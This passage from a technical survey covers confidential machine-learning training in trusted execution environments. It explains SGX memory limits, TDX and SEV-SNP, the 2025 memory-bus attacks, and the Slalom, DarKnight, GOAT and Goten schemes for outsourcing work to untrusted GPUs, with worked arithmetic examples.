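SGX encrypts the contents of memory, but the host can still find out which addresses an enclave uses, for example by manipulating the page tables. This does not matter if every participant sends a complete update, because the enclave goes through all the weights in the same order every time. To save bandwidth, however, participants often send only the largest changes, each as a position and a value. The enclave adds each value to the total at that position, so the addresses reveal which weights changed most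 in each participant's update.

Kato and colleagues show that these positions reveal what kind of data a participant has. The attacker takes public examples of each class, computes which weights they would change most, and compares the result with the observed addresses. In one test, each participant had images from two of 100 classes and sent the largest 1.25% of the changes. The attack identified the classes with about 90% accuracy or more. It also worked on another dataset when the attacker could see only which 64-byte block of memory was accessed, which known attacks on SGX can detect.

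OLIVE closes the leak with an oblivious algorithm, one whose memory accesses do not depend on the data. Take a model with three weights and the incoming changes (3, 0.4), (1, 0.2) and (3, 0.1), where the first number is the position:

1. The enclave adds a zero for every position: (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Each position now occurs at least once.
2. It sorts the list by position, using a method that always compares the same places in the same order.
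3. It goes through the list once and adds up neighbours with the same position. The last entry for each position receives the total, and the others become dummies.
4. It sorts again, which moves the dummies to the end. The first three entries are the result: 0.2, 0 and 0.5.

The sorting takes extra time. Combining updates from 100 participants took a few seconds for a model with about a million weights when each participant sent 1% of the changes. This was more than ten times as fast as PathORAM, a general method for hiding memory accesses.

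Sorting also brought back the paging problem, because it repeatedly compares entries that are far apart in memory. For a network with only 50,890 weights, 3,000 updates, each containing a tenth of the changes, together occupied 122 MB, more than the EPC could hold, and combining them took 290 seconds. Kato and colleagues reduced this to about 10 seconds by processing roughly 100 participants at a time, so that the data fitted in the processor's cache.

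Hiding memory accesses adds much less overhead in the rest of a neural network. *Privado* found that inference has few steps that depend on the input, and that replacing them with steps that run the same way for every input added negligible overhead. Citadel and Plinius do not defend against side channels and leave them to other work.

### The size of the models

The largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained had 15.9 million weights. Kato and colleagues used real models with about 45,000 to 202,000 weights for their attacks and defences, and Yuhala and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits. VGG-16, with 138 million weights, appears only in the inference tests.

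A language model with 8 billion weights is about 500 times as large as Citadel's largest model. In Citadel's design, each training enclave would have to hold 16 GB of weights and 16 GB of gradients, together nearly 300 times the size of its EPC. At the 250 MB per second that SGX paging can reach, loading this data would take more than two minutes, and every training step would have to load it at least once.

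Even with enough memory, the processors would be too slow. At 48 billion operations per token, a processor that does 500 billion operations per second can train on about ten tokens per second. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 3,000 such processors a year, even if they lost no time to communication. Recomputing activations would increase the computation by another third.

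## Larger protected memory on server processors

In 2021, Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors raised the limit on protected memory about two thousandfold. According to Intel's support pages, earlier processors had an EPC of at most 256 MB, while the new ones allow up to 512 GB each, or 1 TB in a server with two processors. Training VGG-16 with a batch of 256 images takes 17.3 GB, and training a language model with 8 billion weights takes 128 GB plus activations, so either fits in one processor's protected memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB before activations, slightly more than two processors can protect.

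These figures are upper limits. The firmware sets the actual EPC size when the machine starts, which can be much smaller than the limit. Dhanraj and colleagues, for example, used a server with 248 GB of memory and an EPC of only about 4 GB.

Researchers often call this hardware second-generation SGX, or SGXv2. The similar name SGX2 refers to instructions that let an enclave add and release memory while it runs.

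### What replaced the integrity tree

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel dropped the integrity tree. Developers had begun to put whole applications in enclaves, and cloud providers wanted SGX on servers with several processors. Storing more of the tree's counters on the chip would have enlarged the protected memory only in proportion, and adding levels to the tree would have slowed memory access further. Without the tree, only encryption slows memory access, and the delay is small.

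The new scheme encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks using AES-XTS, a standard cipher mode. Each encrypted block depends on the key, the address and the contents, but no longer on a counter, so the same contents at the same address produce the same encrypted block until the key changes.

The tree had also stopped some software attacks, so Intel needed other defences against those. The main concern was aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. A hostile operating system could then reach an enclave's data through an address the processor does not treat as protected. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and Intel uses one of them to mark each line that an enclave has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value instead of the contents. If an enclave reads an unmarked line, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.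 The firmware also checks at start-up that no two addresses inside the protected region lead to the same place.

### Confidential virtual machines

With Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the host can assign ordinary memory pages to a confidential virtual machine, and the memory controller encrypts them. Because neither technology needs a separate enclave region, a single virtual machine can use most of a server's memory.

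In TDX, the upper bits of a memory address contain the number of an encryption key, according to a technical paper from Intel (2026). The memory controller looks up the key in a table that software cannot read. Only a trusted Intel module, which runs in a special processor mode, can use the key numbers reserved for protected virtual machines. As in SGX, a mark on each line of memory shows whether protected software wrote it. If the hypervisor reads a line that protected software wrote, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted contents.

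*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how a small security processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine, which the hypervisor can never access. The hypervisor still controls the tables that translate the virtual machine's addresses into physical addresses, so even with encryption it could give the machine the wrong memory by swapping two pages or bringing back an old one. The hardware therefore checks memory accesses against the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page. A mismatch causes a fault that the virtual machine can detect.

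### Inference on second-generation SGX

Lutsch, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Second Generation of Intel SGX for Machine Learning Workloads*, compared a server with early SGX and a newer one with two 16-core Xeon Gold 6326 processors. They ran inference with three networks inside an enclave and outside it on the same machine:

| Network | Memory | Early SGX: time inside | Early SGX: slowdown | SGXv2: time inside | SGXv2: slowdown |
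|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small fully connected layers | 2 MB | 18.1 µs | large | 13.7 µs | large |
| Simplified AlexNet | 80 MB | 35.5 ms | about 10% | 31.5 ms | 3% |
| VGG-19 | 1.4 GB | 2.56 s | nearly 5 times | 0.41 s | negligible |

VGG-19 has three more layers than VGG-16 and did not fit in the old EPC, so its fivefold slowdown came from secure paging. The newer server did not need paging. The smallest network slowed down because entering and leaving the enclave takes about as long as its computation, which takes only 5 to 7 microseconds.

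Using more cores also helped more on the newer server. On early SGX, Quoc and colleagues gained nothing by going from four cores to eight. On the newer server, Lutsch and colleagues found that going from one thread to 16 on a single processor sped up VGG-19 by a factor of 12.9 inside the enclave and 13.9 outside it.

With 32 threads on both processors, the speed-up was only 17 times inside the enclave and 24.9 outside. Lutsch and colleagues suspected the encrypted link between the processors and slow access to the other processor's memory. Later measurements support this. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 language models under TDX and measured an overhead of 12% to 24% on two processors, against 6% to 11% on one. They blame the link encryption and drivers that do not keep data in the memory nearest to the cores that use it. A training run that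 needs more than one processor's memory has to use the link.

### Training with enough memory

Lutsch and colleagues left training to future work, so their benchmark does not show whether enclaves can now train networks. Casella (2025) reports training times in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*. Three servers each trained a network on their own data, and a fourth combined their updates after each of 100 rounds. The TDX servers each had two 64-core processors. The SGX times come from an earlier study by Casella and others, which used servers with two 40-core processors each and ran the training software in Gramine, a small software layer that lets unmodified programs run in enclaves.

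The table gives training times relative to unprotected training on the same servers, without network encryption. The two CIFAR sets contain small colour photographs.

| Network and dataset | TDX | Gramine with SGX off | Gramine with SGX on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 1.08 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 1.79 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.18 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MNIST | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.63 |
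| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-10 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, CIFAR-100 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.75 |

For ResNet-18, most of the slowdown under SGX came from Gramine. Turning on the SGX hardware added only 1% to 8% to the time, compared with 23% to 27% for MobileNetV3-Small. MobileNetV3-Small has fewer weights than ResNet-18 but about three times as many layers, which means more input and output operations in the federated-learning software. Casella suggests this as one reason for its higher overhead under TDX, along with a type of convolution that may run poorly on this hardware.

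With network encryption as well, training took up to 1.5 times as long under TDX and 2.1 times as long under SGX. On early SGX, secureTF took 14 times as long, and Quoc and colleagues concluded that secure training was not feasible. The comparison is not quite fair, because federated learning exchanges updates only once per round and so has less traffic to encrypt. But the newer servers can hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state of ResNet-18 without paging. With 11.2 million weights, these take 179 MB under Adam, nearly twice the usable EPC of an early enclave.

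The older belief was therefore right about the first generation of hardware but not about enclaves in general. However, Casella's networks are small, and the images measure at most 32 × 32 pixels. These results show that protected processors can train networks of this size at a tolerable overhead, but they don't show that the processors can train large language models.

### Adding memory to a running enclave

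Early SGX required developers to fix an enclave's size before starting it. The program could run out of memory if the enclave was too small, and loading took longer if it was too large. Intel warns developers that an enclave with 1 GB of initial working memory takes several seconds to start.

The SGX2 instructions let the operating system add pages later. But the operating system might be hostile, so the enclave has to approve every change:

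1. The program tries to use a page that does not exist yet, and the processor leaves the enclave.
2. The operating system assigns a page from the EPC, which the hardware fills with zeros.
3. The processor re-enters the enclave, which checks and accepts the page.
4. The processor leaves the enclave once more and then returns to the instruction that failed.

*Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (Dhanraj, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) reports that mapping a page this way takes about 30 microseconds, compared with about 8 in an ordinary process. Removing a page is slower still because it takes at least nine switches between the enclave and the rest of the system. Simple use of the new instructions made enclaves load 28% to 93% faster but slowed the programs themselves by up to 58%, with the largest slowdown in a test that constantly allocates and frees memory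 in Python. After changes to Gramine and the SGX driver, programs ran about as fast as with fixed memory, or faster, and still started more quickly.

None of the test programs trained a network, but their results can be used to estimate when the overhead would matter in training. The 128 GB needed to train a model with 8 billion weights fills 31 million pages. Mapping them at 30 microseconds each would take about 16 minutes, which is unimportant in a run that lasts for weeks, as long as the program keeps the memory once it is mapped.

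Training software in an enclave should keep a pool of memory and reuse it for each batch, rather than return the memory that holds its activations to the operating system after every step. For VGG-16 with a batch of 256 images, the activations fill 3.8 million pages. Mapping those pages again would take almost two minutes per step, not counting the time to remove them, while a modern server processor could do the arithmetic in seconds.

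Confidential virtual machines have less of this problem. The guest operating system manages its own memory and involves the host only when it needs more physical pages. Dhanraj and colleagues note that adding those pages requires a similar exchange with the host, but that this happens less often.

### The loss of replay protection

Without the integrity tree, the processor keeps its protections against hostile software but no longer detects replayed memory, so an attacker who controls the memory chips could undo weight updates during training. In their comparison, Johnson and colleagues list no protection against hardware attacks that alter or replay memory.

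Secrecy against physical attackers is weaker too. AES-XTS hides data well from someone who sees the encrypted memory only once, for example after stealing a memory module. But someone who watches a running machine can notice when the same encrypted block reappears at the same address, and can sometimes work out its contents if only a few values are likely.

Newer Intel processors offer an optional integrity mode. The processor stores a 28-bit checksum for each memory line in the error-correction bits, which adds no memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting errors. The checksum detects altered or moved lines but not replay, because an old line still matches its old checksum. Intel's 2026 paper lists no protection against physical replay in either mode.

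### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In 2025, three attacks showed that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could break these protections. All three used a device placed between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, an attack published by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost less than 50 euros. According to KU Leuven, it extracted protected data on both Intel and AMD servers. On Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, it let the attacker read and change SGX-protected memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed memory traffic on the same generation of processors, but the researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they had extracted the keys SGX uses for attestation.

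In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this work to newer servers with DDR5 memory, including machines with TDX and SEV-SNP, using equipment that they report cost less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel still rated as fully up to date. They also recovered a signing key from a virtual machine on AMD's newest processors, even though those processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

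A stolen attestation key is more damaging than a leak of one program's data, because its holder can sign a false statement that a program is running in a protected environment. A customer who checks the statement will find it valid and send the training data and model to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues used this method to run GPU work without protection while passing the attestation checks.

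Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks. Intel (2025) referred to the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues and did not plan to register the Intel findings as a vulnerability. It added that the integrity mode can help against Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. The weakness is in the encryption hardware, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not change this.

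How much this matters depends on who has the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a guarded data centre makes the attacks harder, since somebody has to install the device. KU Leuven counters that maintenance staff or a government could do so. A customer who trusts a large cloud company's physical security, but not every administrator with remote access, has lost fairly little protection. A company that sends its model to be trained on a hospital's own servers has lost much more, because the hospital has physical access to them. In response, some services check that a processor is in a known data centre before sending it secrets.

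### Arithmetic is still the bottleneck

Recent Intel server processors include Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. AMX works inside both SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite a two- to sixfold speed-up of language models from AMX.

They ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on such processors. On a single processor, the overhead was 5% to 6% with SGX and 6% to 11% with TDX, including the 2% to 5% that comes from running in any virtual machine. People read at about 200 milliseconds per token. The two smaller models produced tokens much faster than that, but the 70-billion-weight model needed both processors and was still slower. Five other language models, with 6 to 8 billion weights each, had overheads of 3% to 13%.

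Chrapek and colleagues found that some inference jobs cost less to run on protected server processors than on protected GPUs. Training gains more from a GPU because its large batches use more of the GPU's arithmetic capacity.

With AMX, a core can do at most 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, so a 64-core processor at 2 GHz, like those in Casella's TDX servers, can reach about 130 trillion operations per second. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can reach nearly 1,000 trillion, and the newer B200 more than twice that.

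Training a model with 8 billion weights takes 48 billion operations per token. At these peak speeds, one server processor could handle about 2,700 tokens per second and one H100 about 20,000. Training on a trillion tokens in a year would require 12 of these server processors or about 3,000 of the four-core processors typical of early SGX. One H100 would need about a year and a half, and one B200 less than a year.

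Real programs fall short of these peaks, and both processors and GPUs lose more time exchanging gradients. But even if the TEE added no overhead, the processor would be at least seven times slower than an H100 at this arithmetic.

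## Handing the arithmetic to an untrusted GPU

Until the early 2020s, an enclave could use a GPU only by sending data to hardware that an attacker might control. Researchers therefore looked for ways to disguise the data before sending it and to check the GPU's results. These methods recovered much of the speed that inference lost in an enclave. They also made training several times faster than in an enclave alone, though still far slower than on ordinary GPUs.

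### Why GPUs lay outside the boundary

In SGX, as Duy and colleagues describe it, only the processor and the program in the enclave are trusted. An ordinary GPU is a separate device, and its driver is part of the untrusted operating system. The driver controls what goes into the GPU's memory and which programs the GPU runs. An ordinary GPU can't stop the host from reading that memory or the traffic between the GPU and the processor.

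Encrypting the data in the enclave would not protect them, because the GPU would have to decrypt them before it could compute, leaving both the key and the readable data in memory that the host controls. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) therefore assumes an attacker who controls everything except the processor package, including the host's software, its ordinary memory and the GPU. Researchers had proposed TEEs for other kinds of chip, but *DarKnight* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) noted that none were on the market yet.

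### The speed gap

Hashemi and colleagues measured what this exclusion cost. They trained VGG-16 in an SGX enclave on a four-core Xeon processor and compared it with an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a GPU for gaming computers. The table shows how many times faster the GPU was:

| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products and convolutions | 127 | 149 |
| Replacing negative values with zero | 120 | 7 |
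| Pooling (keeping the largest of several neighbours) | 12 | 5 |
| All operations | 119 | 125 |

The GPU's faster arithmetic accounts for only part of this gap. The GPU can do at most about 11 trillion operations per second, about 23 times as many as a four-core processor of that generation. The remaining factor of about five probably comes from secure paging and software that made poor use of the processor.

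The gap is largest for matrix products and convolutions. These operations are linear, so the result for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate results. They took up 84% of the enclave's training time for VGG-16 and about 60% for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Because they are linear, a system can also disguise the inputs and remove the disguise afterwards. The systems in this section therefore send the linear layers to the GPU, and most of them keep the other operations in the enclave.

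### Slalom, step by step

The first such system was Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh, which blinds a layer's inputs by adding secret random numbers to them. With ordinary numbers, this would leak a little information, since an unusually large sum suggests a large input. Slalom therefore multiplies every value by 256, rounds it to an integer and calculates modulo the prime number *p* = 2<sup>24</sup> − 3, so that results wrap around to 0 after *p* − 1. If the random number is equally likely to take any value from 0 to *p* − 1, so is the sum, whatever the input was.

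A linear layer with weights *W* then works as follows:

1. Before any request arrives, the enclave generates a random vector *r*, computes *u* = *rW*, and stores *u* encrypted in ordinary memory.
2. When the layer's input *x* is ready, the enclave sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (*x* + *r*)*W*, which equals *xW* + *rW*.
4. The enclave subtracts *u* and obtains *y* = *xW*.
5. The enclave checks *y*, applies the layer's non-linear function and moves on to the next layer.

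For example, a layer might have two inputs and two outputs, with *p* set to 101 to keep the numbers small. The input is *x* = (3, 5), and the rows of *W* are (2, 1) and (4, 3). The correct output is (3 × 2 + 5 × 4, 3 × 1 + 5 × 3) = (26, 18).

Suppose the enclave has picked *r* = (60, 97) and computed *rW* = (508, 351), which is (3, 48) modulo 101. It sends the GPU *x* + *r* = (63, 102), which is (63, 1) modulo 101. The GPU multiplies this by *W*, gets (130, 66), and returns (29, 66) after reducing modulo 101. The enclave subtracts (3, 48) to get the correct output, (26, 18), without having sent the GPU the input values 3 and 5.

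The enclave must use each *r* only once. If it blinded two inputs with the same *r*, an attacker could subtract one message from the other to get the difference between the inputs.

### Freivalds' check

A hostile GPU could still return a wrong product. Slalom detects this with a test that Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random vector *s* and compares *Cs* with *A*(*Bs*). This takes 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, whereas computing the product the usual way takes *n*<sup>3</sup>.

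In the example, let the enclave's secret vector be *s* = (7, 20). The enclave has computed *Ws* = (34, 88) in advance. It now calculates two numbers:

- *y* · *s* = 26 × 7 + 18 × 20 = 542, which is 37 modulo 101
- *x* · (*Ws*) = 3 × 34 + 5 × 88 = 542, which is also 37

The numbers match, so the enclave accepts the output. If the GPU had returned (30, 66), the enclave would have obtained *y* = (27, 18), and the first number would have been 44. Some wrong answers pass, but an attacker who doesn't know *s* has only a 1 in 101 chance of returning one.

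The check saves no work on a layer this small. But computing VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, takes 103 million multiplications, while one check takes 29,184. Slalom draws the entries of *s* from about a million possible values and checks each layer twice. For a 50-layer network, the probability that any wrong result goes undetected is less than 1 in 22 billion.

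### What Slalom gained for inference

Tramèr and Boneh used one thread of a desktop processor with SGX and an NVIDIA TITAN XP GPU. They compared Slalom's throughput with that of running the whole network in the enclave:

| Network | Gain with checked results | Gain with checked results and blinded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |
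| MobileNet, modified | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |

The paper's summary gives these results as gains of 6 to 20 times for checked inference and 4 to 11 times when the inputs are also private. The lower ends come from a version of MobileNet without some of its non-linear functions, which made it easier to outsource. With the standard version, checking alone gave a gain of only 3.6 times. The private ResNet results are preliminary because those runs did all the necessary operations but didn't use properly constructed values of *u*. Rounding to integers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

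The unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so private inference with Slalom was still at least 4 to 12 times slower than unprotected inference on the GPU. A faster GPU would hardly have helped, because the GPU's work took up at most 10% of Slalom's running time. The enclave spent most of the rest on blinding, unblinding and checking. VGG-16 also required more than 50 MB of traffic between the enclave and the GPU for each image.

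The gains for private inference also exclude the preparation time. Ng, Chow and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goten* that computing *rW* takes the enclave as long as computing *xW* would have. Slalom therefore does the slow work earlier without reducing it, and once the prepared values run out, the GPU cannot help until the enclave has computed more. Tramèr and Boneh consider this acceptable for a service with irregular requests because the enclave can prepare during quiet periods, but a training run has none.

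### Why the method does not carry over to training

Freivalds' check works in principle for the backward pass, which consists of the same kinds of linear operations as the forward pass. However, Tramèr and Boneh give several reasons why Slalom as a whole does not work for the backward pass.

One problem is that the range of the numbers changes during training. With the fixed multiplier of 256, a gradient of 0.001 becomes 0.256 and rounds to zero, so the weight would not change. A larger multiplier would preserve small gradients, but large values could then exceed *p* and wrap around.

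The weight updates also invalidate the precomputed values of *u*, as they do the stored *Ws*. The enclave would have to recompute *rW* after every batch, so outsourcing would save no computation.

Finally, Slalom gives the GPU the model's weights. This is acceptable if the cloud provider owns the model or the model is public, but a company that trains a valuable model on rented machines would expose it to the provider.

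### DarKnight: mixing inputs instead of preparing masks

DarKnight avoids the preparation by having the GPUs compute the effect of the noise as well. The enclave takes a small group of *K* inputs, which Hashemi and colleagues call a virtual batch, and one random noise vector *r*. It mixes them into *K* + 1 different combinations, called encodings, and sends each to a different GPU. From the *K* + 1 results, the enclave solves for the *K* outputs it wants and the product of the weights and *r*, which it discards. The extra arithmetic is only one product for every *K* inputs, and that product always uses the current weights.

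For the backward pass, the enclave needs the gradient of the weights, which is a sum of each input *x*<sub>*i*</sub> multiplied by *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, the gradient at the layer's output for that input. The forward pass multiplied every input by the same *W*, but here each input has a different multiplier, so the same decoding doesn't work. DarKnight gets around this by recovering only the sum, since training doesn't need the separate products. Each GPU multiplies the encoding it already has by a mixture of the *δ*s, and the enclave adds the results, weighted by secret coefficients chosen so that the noise cancels.

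A small example has two inputs, 3 and 5, a weight of 2, noise of 40, and output gradients *δ*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *δ*<sub>2</sub> = 4. Let the encodings be *x*<sub>1</sub> + *r*, *x*<sub>2</sub> + *r* and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *r*:

| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 43 | 45 | 48 | |
| Forward pass | 43 × 2 = 86 | 45 × 2 = 90 | 48 × 2 = 96 | 96 − 90 = 6 and 96 − 86 = 10 |
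| Backward pass | 43 × 4 = 172 | 45 × 2 = 90 | 48 × (2 + 4) = 288 | 288 − 172 − 90 = 26 |

The forward results are 3 × 2 and 5 × 2, and the backward result is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, as they should be. The real system uses random coefficients and calculates modulo a 25-bit prime. A shorter paper by the same team, *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021), describes a version that uses ordinary floating-point numbers and accepts a leak smaller than the rounding error.

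To detect wrong results, the enclave can send one extra encoding to one extra GPU. It then has more equations than unknowns, so it can compute each output in two ways and check that the results match.

### DarKnight's assumptions

In the example, someone who controlled both GPU 2 and GPU 3 could subtract 45 from 48 and learn the first input. DarKnight's coefficients are secret, but its guarantee covers only attackers who cannot combine the encodings from several GPUs. The enclave can protect against *M* colluding GPUs, though not against all of them colluding, by using *M* noise vectors. This requires *K* + *M* GPUs, or *K* + *M* + 1 with the check.

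Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different providers. They assume that hackers have taken over some of a cloud's machines, not that the provider itself is hostile. The resulting security guarantee is weaker than the one an enclave normally provides.

The GPUs also receive the current weights, so DarKnight does not hide the model from the server. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that weight updates can leak information about the data. They reduce this leak by adding up the updates from many virtual batches in the enclave before releasing the total.

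They also send the *δ*s to the GPUs undisguised, on the grounds that these contain no sensitive inputs. That seems too optimistic, because with the usual loss function for classification, the *δ* of the last layer is the network's prediction minus the right answer, so it reveals the label. In a fully connected layer, the GPUs would know every *δ* and the sum of the products. If the layer has more outputs than the batch has examples, this would generally give them enough equations to solve for the layer's inputs. Adding up more virtual batches prevents this only if the total batch has more examples than the layer has outputs.

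### DarKnight's speed

Hashemi and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.2 million images, with two inputs per virtual batch and three GPUs, just enough for privacy but not for the additional check. When the enclave and the GPUs took turns, DarKnight trained VGG-16 more than 8 times as fast as the enclave alone. The speedup was 4.2 times for ResNet-50 and 2.2 times for MobileNetV2. When the enclave prepared the next virtual batch while the GPUs worked, the average speedup rose to 6.5 times. In a separate test on the small CIFAR-10 images, the disguise and rounding lowered accuracy by less than 0.01.

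Outsourcing the linear operations of VGG-16 also made the work left in the enclave 1.9 times faster, because the enclave had less data to page in and out. Without this effect, the overall speedup could not have exceeded about six times, since 16% of the original work stayed in the enclave.

With turn-taking, the time for VGG-16 broke down as follows:

| Part of the work | Share of DarKnight's time |
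|---|---|
| Linear operations on the GPUs | 4% |
| Non-linear operations in the enclave | 50% |
| Encoding and decoding in the enclave | 19% |
| Moving data between the enclave and the GPUs | 26% |

The small protected memory of early SGX also limited the size of the virtual batch. When the enclave combined updates for a batch of 128, a virtual batch of four inputs worked best because larger ones did not fit in memory. Even the totals of the weight updates were too large to fit, so the enclave had to encrypt them, store them outside and add them up piece by piece.

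### GOAT: checking a sample of the steps

Some training data are not secret. A company might train a network to recognize traffic signs from public photographs and still worry that an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule such as ignoring any stop sign with a certain sticker. GOAT protects only against such tampering. The GPU receives the data and the weights in readable form, and the enclave checks its computations.

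The enclave chooses the images for each batch and supplies any random numbers the network needs. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradients. The enclave then clips the gradients to a narrow range and updates the weights itself. It also picks some steps at random and later recomputes them, using Freivalds' check for the matrix products. If every result is correct, the enclave signs the finished model together with a fingerprint of the dataset.

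Without clipping, one large false gradient might be enough to plant a backdoor, and random checks would probably miss a single false step. Clipping limits how far each step can move the weights, so the attacker has to cheat many times. If *c* steps are false and the enclave checks each step with probability *q*, the attacker escapes detection with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*c*</sup>.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report training 2 to 20 times as fast as in an enclave alone. For VGG networks, verifying a step with Freivalds' check is about 2.2 times as fast as recomputing it, so checking a tenth of the steps is about 22 times as fast as recomputing them all. They state that checking this many steps would have a more than 99.9% chance of catching an attacker who falsifies five steps in every 100,000.

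By the formula above, that holds only for very long runs. With a checking rate of 10%, the attacker's chance of escaping detection falls to 0.1% after 66 false steps, and at this rate of cheating, a run needs 1.3 million steps to include that many. A run of 100,000 steps would include only five, and the attacker would escape 59% of the time. In a run of 370,000 steps, the length of VGG-16's original training, the attacker would escape about 14% of the time.

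The gain thus depends on how many false steps a backdoor needs. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested attacks on three datasets of small images, using six kinds of trigger pattern. An attacker who cheated at randomly chosen steps never succeeded. Sustained attacks usually worked best when the network already performed well on clean images. The team measured speed on ImageNet but did not attack networks trained on it. They expect larger networks to require more false steps, which seems plausible but remains untested.

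TrustFL, another system from 2020, also checks random samples of GPU work, on the devices of federated learning participants. Mo and colleagues list its overhead as about twofold compared with unprotected training.

### Goten: training with hidden weights

Goten hides both the data and the weights from the GPUs. It requires three servers that do not collude, for example at competing cloud companies. Each server has a GPU, and two also have an SGX enclave. Both enclaves hold the training data and the model, and they carry out the same steps.

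To outsource the product of two secret values *a* and *b*, such as an activation and a weight, Goten adapts a protocol that Beaver published in 1991:

1. The third GPU generates two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and sends their product *z* = *uv* to the enclaves. It never receives any training data or weights.
2. The enclaves can generate the same *u* and *v* from a shared seed. They compute *e* = *a* − *u* and *f* = *b* − *v*, and split *a* and *b* into random shares, *a* = *a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub> and *b* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>.
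3. The first GPU receives *a*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>0</sub>, *e* and *f*, and returns *a*<sub>0</sub>*f* + *eb*<sub>0</sub>.
4. The second GPU receives *a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *e* and *f*, and returns *a*<sub>1</sub>*f* + *eb*<sub>1</sub> − *ef*.
5. The enclaves add both results to *z*, and the sum is *ab*.

For instance, let *a* = 3, *b* = 5, *u* = 10 and *v* = 4. Then *z* = 40, *e* = −7 and *f* = 1. If the shares are 3 = 20 − 17 and 5 = 8 − 3, the first GPU returns 20 − 56 = −36 and the second returns −17 + 21 + 7 = 11. Adding *z* to these gives 40 − 36 + 11 = 15, which is *ab*. The real protocol does this with whole matrices, modulo a large prime.

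The scheme can handle changing weights because the enclaves use new random numbers for every product and the third GPU does the multiplication that would otherwise slow the enclaves down. But any two servers that pool their data can recover the hidden values. The first two could add their shares, and the third could add *u* to the first server's *e*.

To handle the changing range of numbers, Ng and colleagues adopted a training method called SWALP. It finds the largest value in each set of weights or activations, scales the others relative to it, and rounds them to 8 bits. The enclaves keep the unrounded weights as ordinary floating-point numbers, so small updates are not lost.

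Ng and colleagues compared Goten with CaffeScone, their own system for training entirely inside an enclave. Both trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on the CIFAR-10 images. Goten processed 196,733 images per hour and CaffeScone 28,800, a 6.84-fold speedup. Falcon, a purely cryptographic system with three servers, processed 1,482 per hour, but it was training a network that needs up to twice as much computation.

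How much faster Goten trained than CaffeScone depended on the accuracy required. Goten reached 85% accuracy 10.8 times as fast and 89% accuracy 4.9 times as fast, but only CaffeScone reached 90% within 200 passes through the data. On images of breast tissue, Goten learned to recognize a common cancer with 86% accuracy in 47 minutes, 7.3 times as fast as CaffeScone.

Ng and colleagues estimated the times by combining measurements from two setups. They measured the GPU work and network traffic on Google's cloud machines, which had no working SGX, and the enclave's work on a desktop computer. Goten loses its advantage over CaffeScone when the network is slower than about 100 megabits per second, and the gain levels off at around 10 gigabits per second. With only two servers, the enclaves can prepare *u*, *v* and *z* themselves in advance, which doubles the running time.

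### How much of the gap remained

Hashemi and colleagues also trained their networks on three GPUs without any protection, which shows how far DarKnight closed the gap:

| Network | Unprotected GPUs against the enclave alone | DarKnight against the enclave alone | Unprotected GPUs against DarKnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 273 times as fast | 11.4 times as fast | 24 times as fast |
| ResNet-50 | 217 times as fast | 5.3 times as fast | 41 times as fast |
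| MobileNetV2 | 80 times as fast | 2.9 times as fast | 28 times as fast |

A VGG-16 training run that takes one day on unprotected GPUs would take 24 days with DarKnight and nine months in the enclave alone. The improvement is large, but few people with an alternative would accept a 24-fold slowdown.

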